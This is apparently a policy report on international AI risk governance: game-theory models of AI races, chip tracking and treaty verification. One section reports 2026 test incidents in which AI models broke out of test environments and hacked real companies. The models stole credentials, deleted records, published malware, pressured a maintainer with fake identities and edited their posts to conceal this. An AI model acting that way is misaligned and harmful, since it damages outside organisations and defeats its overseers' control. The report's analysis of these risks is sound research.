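None of these cases involved biology, where the argument starts from the dual-use problem. FAS points out that a system that helps a scientist analyse biological data may also make harmful experiments easier. More people could then attempt an attack, and an outbreak would cross borders whatever the laws of the country where it started. A government can require its own developers to filter dangerous answers and its own laboratories to check their customers, but a determined attacker could go to a country that requires neither. Countries can prepare vaccines and hospitals alone, but they can't distribute a vaccine as quickly as a software fix. The case for common rules is therefore stronger in biology than in hacking, though it has less direct evidence behind it.

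### AI systems that act outside their operators' control

In the summer of 2026, four leading American developers disclosed or confirmed that their models had entered the systems of real organisations during security tests. The tests were meant to measure how well the models could hack, so the developers ran them without the usual safeguards.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown flaw to leave a closed test environment and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic searched the records of about 141,000 test runs and within three days found three incidents of its own, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth. In all four, Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but an error by Anthropic and its testing contractor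 had left a connection open.

In the first incident, a model mistook a real company for the fictional target of the exercise. It took login details, accessed a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data, and deleted records. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public code library, where it remained for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One system belonged to a security company, and the model used what it obtained there to enter the company's database. In the third, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped after concluding that it was real. The two victims that Anthropic could reach in the first days had not noticed the intrusions.

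Other companies had similar cases. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company after a configuration error, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites one person who said the model had also changed that company's internal systems. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini models had entered three companies' servers in May (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Google had used the same contractor as Anthropic, and Gemini reportedly took no information.

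In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to the faulty setup. After a closer study, it now thinks its models were misaligned, meaning that they behaved in ways the company hadn't intended and didn't want. In its view, they tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real, and they pursued the task even when it could do harm. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped in the real incident continued in most replays, so it may have stopped only by chance.

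*Incident Report*, from the British government's testers at AISI, describes a more alarming case. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models and deliberately gave them internet access. In 10 runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst sequence, an AI agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the person in charge of it. When someone objected, the agent edited its earlier posts to look innocent. Another agent left messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents used its accounts. A person refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

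Anthropic had found no concealment or coordination in its own four incidents. AISI saw both, mostly from the same model, under somewhat different conditions. AISI's testers had mistakenly led some agents to believe that they couldn't solve the exercise within its limits. AISI thinks this contributed to the behaviour, but similar behaviour occurred in runs without that mistake.

These are small examples of lost control. The models were pursuing tasks that people had given them, and Anthropic found no attempt by a model to copy itself elsewhere. Known losses were limited to stolen data and login details, deleted or altered records, and cleanup work. The larger danger in this route is a system that spreads to machines in several countries and resists being shut down. No single government would have legal authority over all the machines, so countries would need to have agreed beforehand whom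 to call and who may switch off which machines.

Domestic rules could have done most of what was needed to prevent the actual incidents. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. Preventing the OpenAI incident would have taken more, because the company's models found a way out of a closed environment. All four developers are in the United States, where a law could require stronger isolation and live monitoring. In an August letter on the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose.

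The duty to disclose may matter more than it seems. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, and Anthropic found incidents going back months. Google's incidents happened in May, but the public learned of them only in September, a delay that TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) criticised. An earlier announcement might have led others to check their tests sooner.

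A national law still leaves a country exposed to tests run elsewhere. AISI, the British agency, was running American models, and the agents' targets were on a platform used around the world. American containment rules would not have applied to AISI's laboratory in London, and British rules would not protect a British company from a careless test in a third country. An international standard would cover both cases, and it might be among the easier ones to agree on, because no developer gains from its test models attacking outsiders.

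### Less safety work under competitive pressure

Testing a model takes time, so a company that skips some of it can release its model sooner and win customers or military contracts. A more careful company then has to cut its own testing or fall behind, and if it falls far enough behind, its caution no longer affects the most powerful systems. Governments can face the same pressure when they fear another country's progress. Garcia expects competition to push militaries to use AI before anyone has tested it enough.

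The incidents of 2026 show that careful organisations did inadequate safety work, but not that competition was the reason. AISI, which has no product to sell, also gave capable models internet access without monitoring designed for the purpose, and it admits that it didn't revisit that decision fast enough as the models improved. Its lapse suggests that safety practices can fall behind rapid progress even where there are no rivals. Competition may still be part of the explanation, since it helps to drive that progress.

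Developers sometimes restrain themselves. OpenAI's policy defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability, which includes finding and using serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level. But a company can change the limits it sets for itself. Anthropic now supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development", partly because its pre-release tests had failed to reveal how badly its models could behave. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in an agreed pace, because it would slow competitors.

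American law could require OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to run a minimum set of tests before any powerful model goes into use, including use inside the company. Because the rule would bind all four, none would fall behind the other three by complying. It would not bind Chinese developers. What national action can achieve therefore depends on how much of the competitive pressure on these companies comes from domestic rivals, which nobody has measured.

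### A decisive advantage for one state or faction

The last route begins with a developer using AI to speed up its AI research. Faster research produces better AI, which widens the developer's lead until the country or group in control can disable its opponents' defences or make their weapons useless. That country or group could then dictate terms to other countries. A faction within the leading country could use the same power against the country's own citizens, as in the Hyperpower scenario from the Ottawa workshop.

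No real case comes close to this, and people disagree about whether it could happen. FAS describes one school that sees AI as a "normal technology", which spreads gradually through institutions as electricity did, giving rivals time to catch up. Another school expects increasingly autonomous systems that could far exceed human ability, and it takes the possibility of extreme concentrations of power seriously. Open models are only a short way behind in hacking tests, which supports the first school for now. The second school can reply that a lead of a few months might be enough if the leading system improved very quickly in that time.

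An international rule would limit how far anyone may develop AI alone, or place the most powerful systems under shared control. The most important country to include would be the one in the lead, which has the most to give up. Other countries could not replace such a rule with domestic law. They could try to build their own systems, but rushing to do so may cause the competition and loss of control described above.

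National action could be enough to protect the leading country's own citizens if it came before any faction took control. A legislature could divide authority over the system between several institutions, so that no president, general or company director could use it alone.

### Threat or aggravating condition?

The hacking cases suggest that missing rules are an aggravating condition. Criminals and spies had the same goals as before, and their victims had left weaknesses open. An agreement on open models might have made the attacks slower or more expensive, but it wouldn't have removed the attackers. This matters in practice because the FAS formula multiplies its three terms, so a country that can't get a treaty can still halve its risk by halving its vulnerability. A government that treats the missing treaty as the main threat may neglect the security of its hospitals' computers.

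Missing rules can endanger a country by changing what governments intend to do. Two governments might both prefer to keep slow human review in their nuclear forces, but only if each trusts the other to do the same. With no agreement and no view into the other's systems, both speed up. The danger comes from the lack of assurance, even though neither government was dangerous to the other at the start. Fear that another country will gain a decisive advantage could work in the same way, by giving a peaceful government a reason to race or even to strike first.

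Missing rules would then raise two factors in the formula, vulnerability and threat. If they doubled only a country's vulnerability, its risk would double. If they also doubled the threat by making cautious actors reckless, its risk would quadruple. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured either effect. A signed agreement might not be enough, because its assurances have to be believable. Two governments that deeply distrust each other might speed up AI development anyway.

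The word "threat" fits best for military escalation and the pursuit of a decisive advantage, where the evidence is thinnest. Loss of control falls between a vulnerability and a threat. FAS notes that the line between the two may blur with very autonomous AI, because weak oversight could produce a system that is itself a danger. The summer's incidents were a mild version of this. Nobody at Anthropic, Google or Meta intended to attack another company, and a gap in testing arrangements was enough to turn a model into an attacker. But the gap was in the practices of companies and their contractors, which their own governments could have regulated.

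## Why might rivals fail to agree even when both would gain?

*Breaking the deadlock* (2026), a report from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that rival powers can't trust each other to keep limits on military capabilities at the frontier of AI. Chatham House doubts that better-designed summits would solve this. Two governments might both rush their AI development even when each is sure it would be safer if neither did.

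### Fear, relative gains and broken promises

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another state feel less safe. The second state arms in response, and both end up less secure. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out in a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, that this is especially likely when nobody can tell defensive capabilities from offensive ones. With AI, the two are unusually hard to tell apart because the technology is dual-use.

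Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a partial remedy in their essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A "cartel" of leading states and companies would make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring it to run on distinct hardware. A country could then expand its civilian AI without alarming its rivals. But if a civilian system can also be used to attack, the distinction would only show rivals which systems a country's armed forces admit to using.

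States may also turn down a deal that benefits them because it benefits a rival more, a concern that international relations scholars call relative gains. Relative gains matter little in a sale of wheat, but the state that gains more from a deal on AI might turn the difference into military power. Chatham House describes the prize in the AGI race as a strategic advantage that rivals could not match, and leaders who see it that way have reason to worry about small differences. The leading country would prefer a limit that freezes both countries' positions, while its rival would want one that lets it catch up. Either limit might be safer for both than no limit, but they could still fail to agree on which to adopt.

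A commitment problem arises when a deal would benefit all the parties but none can trust the others to keep it later. Suppose the leading country offers to share the benefits of AGI if its rival stops competing. Even if the offer is sincere, nothing forces the leader to share once it has AGI and the rival has given up, and the leader's next government may not want to. The rival foresees this, refuses the offer and keeps racing. Inspectors can't do much about this, because there is no breach to find when the deal is signed. The problem is worse if early leads last. Researchers at RAND use the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that becomes lasting, self-reinforcing dominance.

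The same fear could start a war, as in RAND's "Mushroom Cloud Computing" scenario. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so a mistaken belief that a rival is about to win could be enough to start one. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

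James Fearon, in the same collection as Mueller, gives a reason to think the commitment problem is milder than this. He argues that AGI is unlikely to give a country either a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defence against its weapons. Nobody could test such a strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed country that lost the race would still be too dangerous to invade, so it would have less to fear from a broken promise. It might still fear economic domination, which nuclear weapons do little to prevent.

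### A worked example

Suppose two states each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. The table below gives the payoff to one state, and the other faces the same choices. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Racing gives a state a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the other state holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other state races. Racing is better either way, so both states race and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty with no penalties would not prevent the race, because each state would gain by breaking it whether or not the other kept it.

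Now suppose that racing can cause a disaster that hurts both states, such as the release of an AI system that nobody can control. If each state would lose 10 points in a disaster, and the probability of a disaster is 15% when one state races and 20% when both do, each state's expected loss is 1.5 points in the first case and 2 in the second. Subtracting these losses gives a new table.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
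|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | −1.5 |
| Race | 2.5 | −1 |

A state now does better to restrain if its rival restrains (3 rather than 2.5), but it still does better to race if its rival races (−1 rather than −1.5). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither state can improve its payoff by changing only its own choice. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* uses the usual name for this kind of game, the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but a hunter working alone can catch only a hare, and one who waits for the stag while the other chases hares goes hungry.

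The right choice now depends on what each state expects. If p is the probability that the other state restrains, restraining is worth 3p − 1.5(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 2.5p − (1 − p). Restraining is better only if p is above 50%. A state that wants an agreement, and knows that its rival would be better off with one too, will still race if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to race.

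A treaty could do much more in this second game, even without penalties, because neither state would gain by cheating on a partner that complied. But mutual restraint gives a state only half a point more than racing alone, and a modest concern for relative gains would remove that advantage. A state that races alone finishes 4 points ahead of its rival. If it values each point of lead at more than an eighth of a point of its own payoff, it would prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma.

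The result also depends on how much danger the second racer adds. In the example, it adds half a point to each state's loss. If it added more than one point, restraint would be the better choice even against a racing rival, and both states racing would no longer be an equilibrium. It is an equilibrium in the example because one racing state creates most of the danger, so the other can't gain much safety by holding back.

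### Why knowing more about a rival can be dangerous

If agreement depends on confidence in a rival, more information about the rival ought to help. In an early model of an AI race, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, it can do the opposite. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the model has five variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
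- μ (mu) measures how much skill matters. When it is low, a team gains more by cutting corners than by being good.
- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability, c, minus its level of precaution, s. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the team's loss from a rival succeeding instead.

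Armstrong and colleagues work out the Nash equilibrium in three situations. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these results:

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% |

A team that knows neither side's capability has to go by average odds. Lowering its safety slightly improves its chance of winning, but also raises the chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. With these numbers, it never gains by cutting precautions. The weaker a team knows it is, the more reason it has to take risks, so a team in the middle of the capability range takes only half the possible precautions. When both teams know both capabilities, the leading team is only as careful as its lead allows. If the two teams are level, the winner takes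 no precautions.

Less hostility makes the race safer. Halving the enmity lowers the risk of disaster to 0% when teams know nobody's capability, 19% when each knows only its own, and 23% when each knows everyone's. More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. With five teams at full enmity, the risks in the same three situations are 60%, 67% and 67%, so ignorance no longer offers much protection. Ignorance is never the most dangerous of the three situations. When skill and enmity both matter little, teams may be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own.

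The model suggests that some kinds of openness could be dangerous, because a leader that learns its rival is only weeks behind may drop precautions it would otherwise have kept. But this result is a poor argument against inspections under a treaty. The information in the model is about how capable the teams are, while inspectors would mostly look for broken promises, and the teams in the model cannot make promises or decide not to build AI.

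Sarah Kreps, in the collection with Mueller and Fearon, comes close to the opposite conclusion. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states miscalculate because they are unsure of each other's abilities, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is the problem, because it leads companies and countries to cut corners. Kreps is mainly worried about war between states, whereas Armstrong and colleagues model accidents by developers. Disclosing abilities could reduce a general's fear of surprise attack while also alarming a laboratory director who had thought the lead was safe.

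### What shared catastrophic risk changes

Abraham and colleagues give a general version of the worked example. Two countries choose between a baseline pace of AGI development and an accelerated pace with fewer precautions. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than half. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost, c, for the added risk of catastrophe. Accelerating is the best choice whatever the rival does if

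(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country can expect to gain by accelerating alone, before counting the risk. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, that gain is 2. If the shared harm is below 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, but if it is above 2, they are in a game with two stable outcomes, one good and one bad.

With the same payoffs, a country should keep to the baseline if the probability that its rival will do so is greater than the gain from accelerating divided by the shared loss, c. If the gain is 2 and the shared loss is 4, it needs to be more than 50% confident. If the shared loss is 20, anything above 10% is enough. A government that takes catastrophe very seriously can therefore justify keeping to the baseline even if it mostly distrusts its rival.

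But in this model, the bad outcome remains possible however large the shared harm c is. Once the rival accelerates, a country suffers c whatever it does, so it may as well compete for the prize. David Tan uses a similar idea to explain why the United States and China are speeding up investment while acknowledging that AGI could be catastrophic. Standard investment theory predicts that people wait when uncertainty is great, but waiting has little value if a country will suffer from its rival's disaster anyway.

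Companies may face the same trap. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI would, on average, leave each of them worse off. Splitting the same total resources among more firms makes the race more dangerous because a larger share goes to speed. This somewhat supports the view that a world with few developers would be easier to make safe.

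*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the more recent RAND study, starts from a harsher game between the United States and China. Cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but in a single round the equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. Root then adds breakthrough "wonder weapons", repeated rounds, and the possibility of striking first, each of which makes the competition worse.

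Shared catastrophic risk could change the result. When Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control or the spread of AGI to others, the two countries may have reason to cooperate on nonproliferation, meaning efforts to stop AGI from spreading. This is a narrower aim than slowing their own programmes, and they would give up less to achieve it, because both leading countries benefit from keeping others out. Countries without AGI might object to an agreement that protected the leading countries' position but let them keep racing each other.

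Root agrees with Abraham and colleagues that shared danger can make cooperation possible, but neither study shows that it makes cooperation likely. Both results depend on several assumptions, including that governments can see the danger, when in reality nobody knows how much AI development is too much.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Climate negotiators have a similar problem, because warming may become much more damaging beyond a tipping point whose location is uncertain. According to the theory in Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, fear of crossing a catastrophic threshold can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem when everyone knows where the threshold lies, as the shared loss did in the worked example, but the dilemma remains if the location is too uncertain.

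Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. They put the students into groups of ten and gave each €31, of which €11 could go toward preventing a disaster. Each player could buy up to 10 poker chips at €0.10 each and up to 10 at €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each group member €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15.

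In one version, the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips. In four others, they knew only that it lay within a range centred on 150, and a computer picked the number afterwards. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but the pledges weren't binding. If they reached 150 with equal contributions, each player would be left with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody contributed.

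Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would collapse once the range was wider than 15.8 chips. If the range is 10 chips wide, each extra chip within it lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. An expensive chip costs €0.95 after the €0.05 return, so it is worth buying. If the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip lowers the risk by only 5 percentage points, worth €0.75, and a selfish player won't buy it. The group would still benefit from the purchase, because all ten members share the protection.

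| Threshold in chips | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The sharpest change came where the theory predicted, between a range of 145 to 155 and a range of 140 to 160. With the narrower range, even the six groups that had not made certain of avoiding the disaster had at least a 30% chance of doing so. With the wider range, every group suffered the disaster. Earlier research had found that uncertainty about the size of the loss made no such difference, so experts' disagreement about how bad an AI catastrophe would be may matter less than their disagreement about where the danger begins.

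The collapse looks less complete when people play repeatedly. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people in Australia played in groups of six over ten rounds. Each started with $40 and would lose 90% of what remained if the group missed the threshold. With a known threshold of $120, groups had a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. When the threshold could be anything from $0 to $240, the chance was 42%.

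Repetition may not be the only reason for that 42%. The range started at zero, so every dollar contributed reduced the risk, whereas in the German experiment a group that contributed 99 chips toward a threshold of 100 to 200 had not reduced its risk at all.

Hurlstone and colleagues also gave some groups a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 didn't help. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised the chance of escape to 61%, though with only ten groups in each version, the improvement could have been luck. Even then, only two of the ten groups contributed the $132 that would have made them safe, although it would have cost each player just $2 more than an equal share of a $120 total.

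Scientists are far from this precision for AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that uncertainty about how to model the risks has led to different ways of setting limits. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation*, an online essay, argues that people may recognise only in hindsight when AI became a decisive capability, which increases the temptation to strike first. The students in the laboratory at least knew that a threshold existed and what values it could take.

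Cooperation on AI may also be harder because a single reckless developer might cause a disaster however careful the others are. In the experiments, contributions add up, so generous players can make up for a selfish one. A player who contributes nothing also saves a few euros but gains no power over the group, while a state that races to develop AI might gain a great deal.

Other differences make agreement more likely for AI than in the experiment. Two countries have most of the leading developers, and two parties can watch and punish each other more easily than ten anonymous students can. The stakes are also much higher, and in Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, the amount of uncertainty that cooperation can survive grows in proportion to the loss. If the disaster had cost each player €150 instead of €15, cooperation should have survived an uncertainty range about 158 chips wide, enough for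 all five versions of the game. Uncertainty therefore needn't prevent an AI agreement if leaders think the possible loss is far larger than what they would give up through restraint. But they may also think restraint would mean giving up a great deal.

Where fear of crossing the threshold is too weak, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend that countries create their own penalties. Their example is the threat of trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

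### Repeated dealings

All the payoff tables above describe a single decision, but governments deal with each other for decades. A state can therefore restrain itself for as long as its rival does, and race forever once its rival betrays it. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. In the first table, a state that betrays its partner gains 1 point now and loses 2 points in every later round. Both states can keep restraining themselves if the chance of another round is always at least one in three, even though each would do better by racing if they met only once. The threat works only if each side can detect that the other is racing, which a later section discusses.

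This is a serious objection to the pessimistic models, but it applies less well to AGI than to trade or fishing. Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI arrives only once and ends the game. When AGI is very unlikely to arrive in any given round, restraint can last if the countries gain more in the meantime when they all hold back than when they all race. When AGI seems close, a state may expect to win before anyone can punish it for racing. Cooperation also breaks down if everyone knows which round will be the last, because no one has a reason to cooperate in that round, so no one has a reason to in the round before, and so on back to the start. Repeated dealings would help most while AGI looks distant, which may also be when governments see the least need for an agreement.

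Repeated dealings can even make matters worse, as they do in Root's model. They make cooperation possible but don't rule out endless racing, so the outcome depends heavily on the habits the two sides start with.

### Different leaders, different payoffs

Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks, and that governments can steer the companies doing the work. Real leaders may disagree about how dangerous AGI is. Suppose one leader believes the losses are 1.5 and 2, as in the second table, while the other believes they are only 0.5 and 1. The second leader expects 3.5 from racing alone and 3 from mutual restraint, and also prefers racing if the rival races, so this leader will race. The first leader does better to race too, knowing that the second will. The agreement therefore fails, although it would have been stable if both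 leaders had believed the higher figures.

Disagreement about the value of reaching AGI first can also make a race less likely. A government that wants to use AI throughout its economy may care little about being first, and a country that can copy the winner's work cheaply may prefer to come second. Abraham and colleagues accept that a large second-mover advantage would change their results. In the hacking tests described earlier, open models trailed the best ones by only a few months, which suggests that some of the leader's gains might be short-lived.

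*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay by a philosophy teacher, distinguishes the prisoner's dilemma from the stag hunt and lets readers enter their own estimate of the chance of catastrophe. This presents the models more honestly than a single table does. Which game two countries are playing depends partly on what their leaders believe, which can change. Scientific evidence that persuaded both governments of the danger could therefore achieve some of what a treaty would, because each would then choose restraint if it expected the other to do the same.

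### Talking a race into existence

In the second table, whether the two sides reach the good or the bad outcome depends only on what each expects the other to do. Suppose a government thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will restrain, so it restrains too. Then the rival's politicians start giving speeches about winning the AI race, and the government's estimate drops to 45%. The government now does better by racing, even though neither the technology nor the payoffs have changed. The rival notices and concludes that it was right to be worried.

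Chatham House reports that opponents of a slowdown often argue that the winner of the race would gain an advantage no rival could match. They may be sincere, but the other side also hears the argument and learns what to expect. Kreps criticises much of the talk about an AI arms race as alarmist. Game theorists may add to the problem, since an official who learns that racing is the rational choice for both countries may stop looking for an alternative.

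Rhetoric can't explain everything. If the first table is accurate, states would race even if nobody called it a race, and friendly promises would change nothing because both sides would know that whoever made them stood to gain by breaking them. In the stag hunt, talk can do more to help or hinder cooperation. The German students exchanged non-binding pledges in every version of the game. When the threshold was known, 98% kept their pledges, which helped them coordinate, but only 18% did when the threshold was most uncertain.

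## Could states check that an AI agreement was being kept?

The threat of a new AI race can deter cheating only if someone would notice the cheating. Verification, or checking that others are keeping an agreement, is difficult for AI partly because a model is a computer file. A government that promises to delete a dangerous model can keep a copy, and no inspector can prove that no copy exists. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how nuclear inspectors could tell one type of missile from another by measuring its neutrons. No instrument can similarly measure how much harm an AI model could do.

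Most proposals therefore concentrate on hardware. The long computation that produces a model, called training, takes thousands of specialised chips for the most advanced models, and inspectors can count them. But companies and governments also use the same chips to answer customers' questions and analyse military intelligence, so finding the chips reveals little about what they are used for. To learn more, inspectors have to look inside buildings where a country keeps its commercial and military secrets.

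### Enough transparency, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring must reveal enough that a state would expect to be caught cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the deal. It might, for instance, bomb a base its inspectors had mapped. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than a state can safely allow, there will be no deal, even though both sides would have gained from one.

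In their model, one state might arm in secret while the other monitors it. Leaving out the discount for delay, the first state has no reason to cheat secretly if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the deal saves the two sides, which the monitor can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what a successful cheat gains compared with being punished, and k is the cost of the effort. If S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1, τ has to be at least 33% when λ is 10%, and at least about 88% when λ is 20%. States therefore need much closer monitoring of a technology that lets them arm quickly.

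In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if openness carried no military risk. However tempting it was to cheat, the monitored state could open up until detection was good enough. The obstacle is that inspectors would also see other secrets. Coe and Vaynman find that Iraq obstructed inspections even after suspending its banned weapons programmes, because its government expected the United States to use the access to help overthrow it. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Britain had resisted the inspections that broader limits would have needed, because it feared exposing its military weaknesses.

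The trade-off is worse when the forbidden activity is small, quick and similar to civilian work, or happens at secret sites. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places AI training between missile silos, which are large and distinctive, and biotechnology, where the same vessel can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A monitor checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which data centres do work for the military. The monitor could store these records and analyse them years later with better AI. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues more generally that new technologies that improve monitoring don't always make arms control easier.

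Daley describes a possible vicious circle. A state that fears spying limits the data it provides. Its rival is then less sure that the state is complying and asks for more access, which increases the fear of spying. He suggests designing monitoring systems for "filterability", so that they separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what was collected and kept. Nobody has yet shown that this would work against a determined government.

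### A draft agreement on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full treaty, which shows how much checking a strict limit would need. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence and so has a reason to look for ways to make a halt workable. Several of the studies discussed below also come from MIRI.

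The draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The limit is low enough to rule out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as much. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover many universities and small companies. The treaty would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to check.

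The United States and China would lead the coalition and could keep using their own intelligence agencies to check on each other. A country suspected of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. It might then face a challenge inspection of the suspected site. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb the hardware, so a false alarm could start a war.

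Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately. That depends on several methods working together, because each has different gaps.

### Chip registers and tracking

A register records who owns each AI chip and where it is. New chips are fairly easy to follow because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a data centre, and a secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible today.

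Chips already sold are the weak point in verification. Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest but would still miss about a million, enough to fill 100 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be, and no register shows what a chip is computing.

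Chips could report their own location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a design in which a chip exchanges messages with servers around the world, and the delays show roughly where it is. This method could reveal only a general area, and it needs no foreign inspectors. But each chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, and a government that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

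Tracking could start soon because sales records already exist, but secure location reporting needs better protection against tampering. A full register would show a rival how much computing power a country has and who controls it. Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors could check samples of the sales data instead of reading all of it.

### Data-centre inspection

Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Anyone inside a data centre would recognise it as one. Scher and Thiergart say governments could begin these inspections immediately, since they require access but no new technology.

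Counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for. To make that checkable, the operator could log all its work, and inspectors could rerun part of it to see whether the results match. They would need a computer that both sides trusted not to leak the work, which Scher and Thiergart call a "tall order". If doubts remain, inspectors can insist that the operator switch the chips off. This exposes almost no secrets, because there is no work to inspect on an idle chip, but the owner loses the use of expensive equipment.

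Inspections can also miss entire undeclared buildings. Challenge inspections are meant to deal with these, but inspectors first need a reason to suspect a particular site. Unrestricted inspection reveals more about the inspected state than any other method. A government might also refuse entry to a site for genuine military reasons, and its rival could not tell whether it was cheating.

### Monitoring power use and networks

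Large data centres use a great deal of electricity and release that energy as heat, so satellites and electricity records can help find hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how quickly these signs weaken as sites get smaller.

| Size in H100s | Power use | What an observer could see | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
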